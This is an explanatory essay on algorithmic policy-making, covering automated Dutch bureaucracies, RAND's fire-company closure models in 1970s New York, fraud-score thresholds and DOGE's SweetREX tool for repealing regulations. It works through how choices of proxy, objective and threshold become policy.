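# Algorithmic policy-making and the human ability to question it

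## What does it mean for a computer model to make policy?

Algorithmic policy-making is the use of computer programs to set the general rules by which an institution treats people, or to apply such rules without a person reviewing each case. Tax offices, welfare agencies, courts and police forces all do this to some extent. Government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions also has a more provocative name, "algocracy", used in *Algorithmic governance* (Danaher, Hogan and colleagues, 2017). An invented case shows why this is policy and not just many single decisions.

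Suppose forty caseworkers in a benefits office read applications for a hardship payment and decide, within the law, who is in enough need. The office then buys a decision model, a computer program that takes data about cases or places and returns a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a rule. This model scores each applicant's need from 0 to 100, and the office pays everyone who scores at least 60. If 10,000 people apply in a year and 700 of them score between 60 and 64, a manager who raises the cut-off to 65 takes the payment away from those 700 people without anyone reading their applications. The manager has made a policy rule, a general instruction that settles many cases at once. Whoever chose the original cut-off made one too, as did whoever chose the data from which the program computes need. The old office also had a policy, but forty people made it between them, one file at a time,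 and an applicant turned down by a strict caseworker might have been approved by another.

Agencies make such choices without noticing them. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger 2019) describes a US Department of Agriculture program that searched the debit-card records of food-stamp purchases for signs of fraud by shops. In 2002, based on the program's results, the department barred several groceries that served mainly Muslim East African communities. The program had flagged large purchases minutes apart, totals in even dollars, and a few households that made several unusually large purchases in one month. The reporter Florangela Davila found ordinary explanations for all of these patterns. Women from these communities often shopped in twos and threes. Many lacked transport and bought a lot on each trip, they ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of by the pound, and some bought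 a whole goat at once. Someone had chosen, deliberately or by default, to use one model of fraud for all shoppers instead of separate models for groups with different habits. Mulligan and Bamberger rightly call that a policy decision.

US law does not push agencies to treat adopting a computer model as making policy. They buy most of these systems under rules about price and fair bidding, and federal law exempts contracts and internal management from the procedures for adopting policy. Mulligan and Bamberger note that the Internal Revenue Service has publicly classed its predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy that needs no public feedback.

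### Four degrees of influence

How much a model decides depends on what officials do with its output. At the lowest level, the model only informs them. A caseworker sees the score beside the file and still makes the decision. At the next level, the model makes a recommendation, which stands unless someone objects. At the third, the model decides cases, and the letter goes out without an official having read the application. At the highest level, the model proposes or writes the rule itself, such as a cut-off or the wording of the eligibility regulation.

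*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student-grants office went through most of these stages in about twenty years. Before computers, its officials often knew the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department decided, after seeing a student arrive by car, that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The first computers came in the mid-1960s, to store information and print the officers' decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decision and the officer could do little more than accept or reject it, though the officer was still formally responsible. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer made the decision, and a person assessed the case only if the student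 formally objected.

Each step made the next one easier. A computer that prints decision letters needs categories of letter, and once those exist, staff can assess more cases by a standard method. That method then determines which facts the office has to collect. Politicians approved the funding and legal changes along the way, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, they never explicitly debated whether they wanted the result.

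The highest degree was still mostly a forecast when Mulligan and Bamberger wrote. They cite scholars who foresaw "rulemakings 'by robot'", such as stock-market rules that change in real time. (Rulemaking is how a US federal agency proposes, takes comment on and adopts binding regulations.) The forecast has since come closer to reality, as the US government now uses SweetREX, an AI system that the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, discusses in connection with rulemaking.

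A more common classification, which Danaher and colleagues trace to military usage, sorts systems by whether humans are in, on or off the loop. The three categories correspond roughly to informing, recommending and deciding, but none obviously fits a model that writes rules.

The degrees help show where to look, but a low degree doesn't prove that a tool has little effect. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT, software that examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use for initial disability claims. On Talbert's account, eCAT leaves the decision to the examiner but leads them through five steps, screen by screen, and produces the written explanation that judges later read. The agency once changed the software so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a decision on a particular numbered rule. This changed the regulation's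 effect across cases without changing the regulation itself. Talbert, a data scientist writing an opinion piece, thinks some changes of this kind should go through rulemaking. An agency could reply that the tool merely organises individual judgements, and federal law does exempt rules of procedure. In response, Talbert would require rulemaking only where use of the tool is mandatory, the tool closes off lines of reasoning that the law allows, and its output becomes the record that courts review.

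### From the clerk to the designer

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between outcomes that the law permits. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion, such as welfare workers, tax inspectors and police officers. He argued that their routines and daily choices effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Bovens and Zouridis build on this argument and ask where the discretion goes when agencies adopt computers.

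"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" distinguishes three kinds of organisation. In a street-level bureaucracy, case managers are the most important staff, and the computer registers data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but fixed templates and programmed decision trees leave them little to decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases. The most important people are the system designers and the lawyers and IT experts who work with them to turn the statute into something a computer can execute. They decide which definition of income to use, what a vague term means, and which databases to connect. The designers of the student-grants system, for example, had to translate the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. The system had applied that interpretation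 to everyone, whereas a clerk who misread the law in a single case would have given only one student the wrong grant.

One good argument for the change is that a decision made by software doesn't depend on whether an official saw someone arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported them fully, and that most errors arose where the support was partial and civil servants relied on it too heavily. But automated decisions can also be more rigid. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system that followed, a camera photographed the number plate, a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine, and the law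 no longer permitted a reduction for a missing sign.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to the thesis with newer Dutch cases. Computers made 77% of child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submitted each year. Officials judged only the returns that rules in the software picked out for them. Developers had gained freedom since 2002. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of them worked in a separate building and regularly suggested small changes to management. The group had no formal power to decide anything, but in practice it steered much of the software. Data analysts, who search the records for patterns of fraud or error, had also gained wide latitude. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve each new application or link, but Zouridis and colleagues leave it to further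 research to establish how closely they looked.

The clerks may have kept some of their discretion, however. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that front-line staff still had room for interpretation and that the technology concealed it. A more recent review, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), concludes that AI changes how agencies organise discretion more than whether it exists. Inspectors and caseworkers still exercise judgement through screens and scores, and some caseworkers reported that predictive scores drew attention towards "easier" clients. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes discretion as becoming concentrated among a small number of designers and data analysts, which is closer to the original diagnosis.

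A caseworker may still choose whom to telephone first even though a designer elsewhere has decided what counts as income for the whole country. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim from the start to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, especially where the law already has an if/then form. They did not extend it to teaching or nursing. Their evidence comes from a handful of Dutch agencies, but within those limits it is good evidence that a few technical staff now make choices that many clerks used to make.

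### Auditing and contesting

People who object to such a system may want to be able to audit it, by examining how it works and performs across many cases, or to contest a decision or rule, by challenging it before someone with the power to change it. These two abilities are easily confused.

A Wisconsin court sentenced a man named Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit further crimes. Loomis could contest the use of his score, but he could not audit the program. The state's supreme court heard his challenge and allowed judges to keep using such scores, with written warnings about their limits. Mulligan and Bamberger report that the courts were never able to establish how the program used gender, which Wisconsin does not allow as a factor in sentencing. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with a "norming" group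 of the same gender. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question, but argued against review on the ground that nobody knew how COMPAS handled it. The court declined the case in 2017, though not necessarily for that reason.

The reverse is harder to find in a pure form. The nearest example is the risk-assessment software used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which could once recommend that officers release a person. ICE removed that option. Talbert cites a study which estimated that the change cut releases by half, so outsiders could detect the new rule and measure its effect across cases. But ICE made the change in the software's settings, without formal rulemaking, so there was no comment period in which anyone could oppose the rule before it took effect. The example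 is only approximate because someone could still conceivably have sued afterwards.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people affected by it or in charge of it cannot find out or understand why it gave its result. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article that writers still build on. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) describes these sources and gives a remedy for each.

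Some algorithms are opaque because they are kept secret, whether by a company protecting its product or by an agency that fears people will game the system. Legislation that pushes decision-makers towards open software could help. Secrecy can prevent the agency itself, as well as citizens, from seeing how an algorithm works. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied the algorithm, with the full list of factors and their weights, and an account of how it was developed. Most of the other agencies did not have access to the algorithm or its design themselves.

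Another source is lack of technical skill. Most citizens, judges and officials cannot read code, so publishing it helps them little. Education would help, as would independent experts who advise the people affected. The last source is the scale and complexity of models that learn from data. Such a model adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls the result a "cognitive mismatch", because the computation does not break down into steps that a person would recognise as reasons. Lepri and colleagues suggest using a simpler model, which may be less accurate.

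Distinguishing the sources of opacity matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. If a court orders a company to hand over its model, the model is no longer secret, but it is just as complex. The categories also overlap. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people with all the necessary training may still be unable to interrogate a model because it has too many weights to work through. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's scheme from algorithms to the institutions that govern AI and adds sources she did not consider, including strategic behaviour by the system being supervised.

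### What an inspector can read

Some models reveal much more than others about how they work. Danaher and colleagues distinguish "top-down" algorithms, for which programmers write all the rules, from "bottom-up" ones, which derive their own rules from large data sets.

A top-down, hand-written formula can be opaque even without machine learning. In theory, an inspector can read that an income above a certain figure means refusal, look up the statute, and work through a case with a pencil. But in the child-benefit and tax systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, the content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts. None of the rules had been learned from data, but the programs were old and staff had added to them for years.

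An inspector of a simple statistical model, such as Allegheny County's, can read the list of factors and their weights to see what raises the score and by how much. To check whether a pattern in past data holds for the people the agency now scores, the inspector also needs outcome data from that population. A California study recommended against COMPAS partly because it was unclear whether formulas built on a sample of New York probationers would carry over to California's prisoners and parolees. Wisconsin had not yet completed a check on its own population when its courts used COMPAS on Loomis.

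A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. The computation that turns a prompt into an answer is much harder for an inspector to read than the prompt and answer themselves, which are in ordinary language and make the system look more open than a table of weights. Current models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) observes that even full access to them may not reveal what caused a particular output. An agency that rents its model from a company often lacks that access. SweetREX runs primarily on Google's Gemini, and the Center for Progressive Reform infers that the federal government probably does not fully understand how Gemini was trained.

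## How does a model turn the aim of efficiency into a rule?

In the early 1970s, New York City used a one-line formula to help decide which fire companies (engine or ladder trucks with their crews) to close. The formula is easier to inspect than a language model because anyone with a calculator could check the arithmetic. It is therefore unusually easy to see how people's choices turned "efficiency" into a list of firehouses.

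Between 1963 and 1968, the number of fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 to 227,000 while the fire department's resources barely grew. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. Mayor John Lindsay brought in the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had grown out of research for the US Air Force, and its analysts ran a fire project from 1968 to 1975. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, describe how the team slept in firehouses, sat beside the dispatchers and spent months cleaning up the department's punch cards. Kolesar was on the team, so this is a participant's account.

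An analyst can't decide where to station a fire engine from the aim of "efficiency" alone, so the team needed a proxy, a measurable quantity to stand in for what the department cared about. It also needed an objective, the quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and constraints, the limits that any plan had to respect. Then it could estimate from data how the proxy changes when fire companies move, the only step that is mainly a question of fact, and use that estimate to identify which companies to close.

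### Travel time in place of lives

A fire department exists to prevent deaths and damage, but an analyst comparing two maps of firehouses cannot easily compute how many people would die under each, because deadly fires are rare and a lot depends on when somebody notices the smoke. The analyst can compute how long the engines would take to arrive. Carter and Ignall (1970) openly discussed this substitution in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, describing it as the use of "internal" measures of performance (here, response times) as proxies for "global" ones (deaths and property damage).

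Travel time is a practical measure because it is generally the only part of the response that changes when a department redeploys its companies, according to *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, RAND's guide for city planners (Walker, 1975). But Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the project's most persistent critics, object that it leaves out much of the difference between a fire in a tenement and one in a detached house. They make this argument in an excerpt from their 1998 book, *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017). The modellers counted only the time it took to reach the street alarm box. Getting the first stream of water on the fire can take another two to ten minutes, and it takes longer in crowded buildings.

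The modellers knew they were presuming a link between response times and harm. Thomson (2012), writing in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes a 1975 article in which they presumed that shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". According to the Wallaces, Edward Ignall of the RAND team had already asked his colleagues in a 1972 or 1973 memo what a minute of response time was worth, and proposed using the department's records to compare damage with distance. The memo seems more like an analyst noticing a gap and wanting to fill it than proof that the staff knew their work was unethical, which is how the Wallaces read it.

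RAND later filled part of the gap. *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) used data from 115,000 building fires between 1968 and 1970, and counted a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15 percent of the building's contents. The share of fires that were serious when the first company arrived rose with distance in nine of the ten cases it examined. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share typically rose by about 5 percent for each extra mile. Distance was therefore a reasonable proxy for the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is less clear. If the 5 percent is proportional, an extra mile turns 100 serious fires into 105. If it means five percentage points, an extra mile could double the number, since only 3 to 7 percent of fires were serious when the companies set out. The other comparisons RAND reports alongside it are proportional, which favours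 the smaller effect. RAND published the test about five years after the city had closed the first companies.

Choosing a proxy is a policy decision, because anything the proxy omits has no influence on the rule unless someone adds it separately. The same problem arises when hospitals and insurers use past health costs as a proxy for need.

### The square-root law

After many days in a room covered with maps of fires and firehouses, Kolesar wondered aloud why there was no simple general law of fire protection. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied at once that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, because distance is the square root of area.

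Blum's reasoning is easy to follow. If N companies share an area of A square miles, each covers A/N square miles on average. A square patch of that size has sides √(A/N) miles long, and the typical trip within it is some fixed fraction of a side. Four times as many companies therefore halve the average trip. *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances* (Kolesar and Blum, 1973) supported the law with theory, simulations and measurements. In Walker's version, which allows for companies that are already out at a fire, the average distance to the nearest free company is

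D = k × √(A / (M − b))

where M is the number of companies in the region, b is the average number that are busy, and k is a constant that depends on the streets and on how the companies are spread out. For fire engines and ladder trucks, k came out at about 0.55 in the cities RAND studied. Walker works an example with a rounder constant of 0.5. Ten companies cover 4 square miles and one of them is busy, so the average trip is 0.5 × √(4/9), or a third of a mile.

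The team also had to convert distance into time, and nobody in the department knew how fast its engines went. In the summer of 1971, RAND had crews time more than 2,000 runs with stopwatches. Some firefighters resented the study and threw stopwatches against firehouse walls. On short trips an engine never reaches cruising speed, and the time grows with the square root of the distance. On longer trips, each extra mile adds the same amount of time. Using average values from several cities, Walker gives the time in minutes for a trip of D miles as 2.10 × √D up to 0.38 miles, and 0.65 + 1.70 × D beyond that. The second formula implies a cruising speed of about 35 miles per hour.

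The Wallaces criticize the data behind this. They report that eleven of the fifteen units in the stopwatch study worked in Manhattan below 14th Street, that none worked in the Bronx, and that RAND had at first assumed a speed of 20 miles per hour. Their criticism of the sample is fair, but Walker reports that later experiments in other cities, including Yonkers and Wilmington, gave surprisingly similar values, so a better sample might not have changed the formula much. Fire officials still use work of this kind. MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, a guide from an advisory service for towns in Tennessee, cites the RAND reports for an equation that helps judge how large an area one station can cover.

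Under the law, each extra company shortens the average trip by less than the one before it. So when a city wants to save money, removing a company from a district where companies are close together appears to do little harm. In a district of 4 square miles with eight free companies, removing one lengthens the average trip by about 140 feet. In a district of 12 square miles with three free companies, removing one lengthens it by about a quarter of a mile.

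The formula also uses the average number of busy companies, which can mislead where fires come in bursts. In an extreme case, four companies cover 4 square miles, and all four are free half the time but only one is free the other half. If alarms are equally likely at either time, the true average trip is about 19% longer than the formula predicts, because trips are so long when only one company is free. Walker says that the formula held up remarkably well in tests under a wide range of realistic conditions, so the usual error is probably much smaller. Still, the Wallaces' complaint that RAND planned for averages is strongest for the busiest neighbourhoods. They also complain that about half of all areas will get worse service than the average, but something like this is true of any plan.

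### Equal travel or the shortest average trip

A simplified example shows how much the choice of objective matters. One district covers 4 square miles and another covers 12. Each has eight companies, and the smaller district has five alarms for every one in the larger. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every company is free when an alarm comes in and that k is 0.55.

The average trip is now 0.389 miles in the small district and 0.674 miles in the large one. An official who thinks that everyone deserves an equally fast response will want to equalise these distances. Under the square-root law, this means allocating companies in proportion to area, with 4 in the small district and 12 in the large one. The average trip in each district is then 0.55 miles. But most alarms come from the small district, where trips have become longer, so the average distance per alarm rises by about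 26%, from 0.436 to 0.55 miles.

Another official wants to make the average distance per alarm as short as possible. A plan is best when moving one company in either direction would raise that average. Under the square-root law, each district then gets companies in proportion to the cube root of the product of its area and the square of its number of alarms. Here the formula gives 10.7 and 5.3 companies, and the best plan in whole companies is 11 and 5.

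| Plan | Companies (small, large) | Average trip, small district | Average trip, large district | Average trip per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 8, 8 | 0.389 miles | 0.674 miles | 0.436 miles |
| Equal distance | 4, 12 | 0.550 miles | 0.550 miles | 0.550 miles |
| Shortest average | 11, 5 | 0.332 miles | 0.852 miles | 0.418 miles |

Both officials, using the same data and formula, could truthfully say that they are making the service more efficient or more fair, even though one takes half the companies out of the busy district and the other sends three more in. The choice of proxy also affects how large a change looks. With Walker's formula for travel time, the 26% increase in distance becomes an increase of about 14% in time, or 12 seconds per alarm, which is the figure a mayor defending the plan would probably prefer to quote.

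There are good arguments for each objective. A family in the quiet district has as much to lose in a house fire as any other, and may think it unfair to wait longer because its neighbours have fewer fires. But minimising the average trip gets help to the typical caller sooner. Firefighters might care more about workload. Under the equal-distance plan, a company in the small district would answer 15 times as many alarms as one in the large district, up from 5 times as many now.

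RAND's analysts built this choice into a later model as a setting that the user has to supply. *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (Rider, 1976) describes a trade-off parameter whose value determines the objective. According to Walker's guide, a value of 0 equalises average travel times between regions, 1 minimises the average travel time for the whole city, and a large value evens out the workload. An intermediate value came close to how several cities had placed their companies, which suggests that fire chiefs had been striking a compromise without writing it down.

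Analysts of other city services face the same trade-off. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024) examines how New York's parks department should ration inspections of the problems people report, and treats equity and efficiency as goals where gaining more of one means giving up some of the other. *Police Sector Design Incorporating Preferences of Interest Groups for Equality and Efficiency* scores possible patrol areas by the separate preferences of citizens, police and administrators. This makes each group's preferences explicit, though it doesn't settle whose should prevail.

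### From the formula to a list of closures

People set many of a model's constraints, though these can look like facts that an analyst has to accept. In New York, according to the Wallaces, the analysts sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes, from valuable commercial property down to one- and two-storey frame houses, and equalised response times only within each class. An area that did better than its class average stood to lose a fire company. In the modellers' own description, which Thomson quotes, they likewise looked for areas with "favorable response times" where a closure would still leave the response as good as in other regions with the same hazard.

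A lot then depends on which neighbourhoods are put in the same class. The Wallaces object that RAND put East Flatbush in Brooklyn, Astoria in Queens and Riverdale in the Bronx into one class, although their housing and population density were quite different. If a neighbourhood of old tenements shares a class with safer places, its short response times look like a surplus. A different classification could have protected such a neighbourhood without any change to the formula.

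The firefighters' union also limited the department's options for saving money. Alarms peaked in the evening, but the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock. RAND's analysts devised several ways to match staffing to the time of day, and Green and Kolesar report that the union's opposition defeated them all.

In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies in the initial response to alarms that seemed less likely to be serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975) claims that the changes saved the department over $5 million a year, reduced its companies' workload and spread the companies more equitably across the city. The $5 million, a little over 1% of the department's $375 million operating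 budget, is the modellers' own figure, which they also used in their entry for a management-science prize. It covers only the fire department's savings, so it would not include the loss to a tenant whose furniture burned because an engine came later.

People involved in the dispute disagree about how much the 1972 closures depended on the model. The Wallaces call it the sole basis for them. Walker calls the square-root formula the department's principal model, while RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says that the changes were based "partially" on the analysis. Walker's description is probably the fairest, because he worked on the project and had no reason to exaggerate its part in an unpopular decision. Even if the model was the principal one, other considerations could still have influenced the closures.

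By 1974 New York was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office, rather than a model, called for further closures. The fire department used RAND's models to look for closures that would increase travel times the least. In December 1974 and June 1975, it used the model with the trade-off parameter to help determine which regions should lose companies. It later used another program to compare individual firehouses within a region. By Green and Kolesar's count, the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies by 1978. Thomson says that the Wallaces' critique concerned 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. The two sides may be counting relocations differently.

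Politics also affected which recommendations survived. Green and Kolesar concede that "overtly political" considerations came into play, and the Wallaces say that the city often reopened companies in white or integrated middle-class neighbourhoods. The analysis helped the city defeat the union and residents when they challenged the closures in court. In Trenton, New Jersey, politics stopped the plan altogether. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey et al., 2018) recounts that an analysis had found a way to run fewer companies and improve protection, but that the mayor gave in to election-year pressure and dropped the plan at the last moment. Walker adds that an analyst in Trenton's administration later used the same program, which only estimates what a given arrangement would do, to work out more politically acceptable arrangements.

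### Did the closures cause the fires?

Large parts of the South Bronx and other poor neighbourhoods burned during the 1970s. The Wallaces say that by 1978 they had discovered that the cuts RAND recommended "triggered an epidemic of building fires" and sped up the abandonment of buildings. In 1980 they took the argument to the journal *Management Science*, writing in *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Wallace and Wallace, 1980) that a recent article about the models' spread to other cities raised serious questions of professional responsibility and competence. The modellers replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues, 1980), complaining that the Wallaces were using an article that barely mentioned New York to repeat allegations from the previous three years.

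Neither side seems to have changed its view much since. In 2004 Green and Kolesar wrote that left-leaning commentators had portrayed the team as "cold-blooded Dr. Strangeloves", and they presented the project as a success with some frustrations. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, looked for reasons for the project's high impact that other modellers could learn from.

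There is good evidence for one part of the Wallaces' case, that the closures fell mostly on places with many fires. Thomson convincingly argues that this happens because a growing fire department puts new companies where the fires are, which shortens travel times there. In 1968, for example, the firefighters' unions forced the city to open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods. When the money runs out, the short travel times make it look as if these places have more companies than they need. Thomson found the same pattern in New York's closures of 2003 and its proposed closures of 2011. Of the 26 companies closed or proposed for closure, 21 were in or right next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Census tracts with more serious fires than average also had a higher poverty rate, 22% compared with 14%.

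The Wallaces also believe that the city intended the harm. They connect RAND's work to a 1970 memo in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, used New York's alarm figures as evidence of "social pathology" and recommended "benign neglect" on the issue of race. They also connect it to "planned shrinkage", withdrawing services from declining neighbourhoods, which the city's housing chief Roger Starr was urging in 1976. These documents show what some powerful people thought about the neighbourhoods, but they are weak evidence that the analysts shared the aim, and intent isn't needed to explain the closures. In the stylised example above, equalising distance takes half the companies out of the busy district, and the calculation uses only areas and numbers of companies.

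The claim that the cuts triggered the epidemic is harder to defend, because the fires came first. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, and the Wallaces themselves date the contagious spread of building fires to that year and say the city knew about it by 1970. The first closures came in November 1972. The cuts could plausibly have made an existing epidemic worse, because a company that is busy at one fire arrives late to another. The second fire then grows, occupies more companies for longer and leaves fewer for the next alarm.

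It is very difficult to say how much worse the cuts made the fire epidemic. In the same few years the city also sent fewer companies to many alarms, reduced the crew of each engine from five to four, and installed new street alarm boxes that many people did not know how to use. Landlords were abandoning buildings as well. A comparison of fires before and after the closures can't separate these causes. RAND's study of severity suggests that a slightly longer trip did little harm by itself, at least if its 5 percent per mile is proportional, because closures usually add only a fraction of a mile. But that study used data from before the cuts and measured how bad a fire was when the first company arrived, so we can learn little from it about a night when all the nearby companies are out. The Wallaces have good grounds for saying that the method took protection from the places that burned most,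 and this very likely made some fires worse. But their evidence doesn't show that the closures started the epidemic, or what share of the destruction they caused.

### A threshold for a fraud score

A fire department decides where to place a fixed number of fire companies, while an agency that looks for fraud decides which people to investigate. The agency's rule is usually a threshold, the score above which it treats a case differently, and that single number can be the value judgement.

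Suppose a decision model gives each benefit claim a probability p that it is fraudulent. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly accusing an honest person, and C2 the cost of missing a fraud. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. If the agency acts on a claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is cheaper when

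p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

and this is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose a wrong accusation costs the agency $500 in staff time and a missed fraud costs it $4,500. The threshold for accusing someone is then a fraud probability of 500/(500 + 4,500), or 10%. About nine in ten people just above the threshold have done nothing wrong, but the agency accuses them anyway because missing the tenth would cost it nine times as much as a wrong accusation.

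The $500 covers only the agency's own costs. An honest person may lose payments for months, fall behind with the rent or need to pay for a lawyer. If officials put this harm at $4,500 and include it, C1 rises to $5,000 and the threshold becomes 5,000/9,500, or about 53%. Consider 1,000 people who each have a 30% probability of fraud. With the first set of costs, accusing all of them costs $350,000 in mistakes and leaving them alone costs $1,350,000, so the agency accuses them. With the second set, accusing them costs $3.5 million and leaving them alone still costs $1,350,000, so the agency leaves them alone. The model and its scores are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether someone decided to count harm to the accused as a cost. Officials can also make that decision in words, as with the cost criteria in the prompt for SweetREX.

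Agencies often choose a threshold without doing this calculation, for instance by investigating as many of the highest-scoring claims as they have staff for. Anyone who knows the threshold can still work out how much worse missing a fraud would have to be than accusing an honest person for that threshold to be justified. It would have to be nine times as bad at a threshold of 10%, and one and a half times as bad at 40%. A legislator or journalist without access to the model can ask the agency to defend this ratio, even if the agency has never discussed it.

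This assumes that the scores are accurate, meaning that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have committed fraud. If the model overstates the risk for some group, as the US Department of Agriculture's program apparently did for the East African groceries, members of that group cross the threshold too easily, however carefully officials set it.

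## What do officials decide when a language model drafts or repeals rules?

SweetREX is a tool for finding and repealing federal regulations, with cost criteria written into its prompt. The US DOGE Service, a cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. The tool was named after its creator, a third-year economics undergraduate, according to *FAR from the APA*, a Notice & Comment article by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform.

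Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* describes a leaked presentation in which DOGE claimed that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted". Agencies were to finish listing regulations to cut by September 1, and DOGE would combine their lists into a "delete list" of half of all federal regulations. President Trump had also ordered agencies to repeal ten regulations for every new one. The objective, in the sense used for the firehouses, was therefore the amount of regulation removed. One of the tool's advertised features was a count of the words it eliminated, which is a poor proxy for the burden a regulation imposes.

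### What the model reads

*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, a file of DOGE's guides and slides for HUD, shows most of the process. The legal group Democracy Forward obtained it through freedom-of-information requests. For each section of a regulation, the program looks up the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority, fetches their text from the official US Code website, and gives it to the model. DOGE's slide on inputs lists only these statutes, with no data on what the regulation costs and no copy of the agency's stated reasons for adopting it. But DOGE promised to include "basic economic impact", with a more complex version to follow in a month or so.

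The model compares each section with nine criteria, which DOGE derived from a 2025 executive order and from *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. Under the first four criteria, a regulation fails if it lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute, raises serious constitutional concerns, rests on an unlawful delegation of Congress's power, or settles a major issue without clear authorization. The eighth criterion covers regulations that merely restate the statute, and the ninth covers those that explicitly classify people by race, whatever the intent.

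Criteria 5 to 7 require judgements about cost and burden. A regulation fails if its costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, if it unjustifiably impedes things like innovation or economic development, or if it places undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprises. To apply the fifth criterion to a rule that makes landlords inspect subsidised flats every year, a person would want to know what the inspections cost, how many injuries they prevent, and how much weight an injury should have against the landlord's expense. The statute is unlikely to contain the answers. Unless someone supplies them, the model can only use its training or hints in the prompt.

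DOGE's prompt was more than 8,000 words long, but the government withheld it under Exemption 5, which protects privileged discussions within and between agencies. It also withheld the content of a slide headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". Outsiders can therefore learn only that DOGE wanted a high threshold. They can't work out what trade-off it implies, which they could do with a fraud score.

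The legal criteria are difficult too. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee says that *Loper Bright* only vaguely describes the ways Congress can delegate authority, and that a language model couldn't make reasoned judgements about them. That is probably too strong, since current models can write a competent analysis of a court decision, but checking the analysis is harder. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, points out in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that an agency lawyer can check whether a rule fits one particular case, but would find it much harder to verify that it fits all the relevant precedents.

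### What it takes to disagree

HUD's reviewers received the results as a spreadsheet with one row per section. The tool marked each section as "statutorily required" or not, and the reviewer could agree, disagree or exclude the section from the process, for example because another rulemaking already dealt with it.

Congress often allows an agency to make whatever rules it considers necessary, without requiring any particular one. A section can therefore be lawful without being required, and DOGE's process starts from the assumption that such a section should be eliminated. DOGE told reviewers that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case".

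It also asked for different amounts of writing, depending on what the reviewer wanted to do:

| Tool's finding | Reviewer wants to | Reasons requested | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Delete | None | Policy review of the section ends |
| Not required | Keep | Three to four sentences | Look for clauses to delete |
| Required | Keep | None | Look for clauses to delete |
| Required | Delete | About one sentence | Policy review of the section ends |

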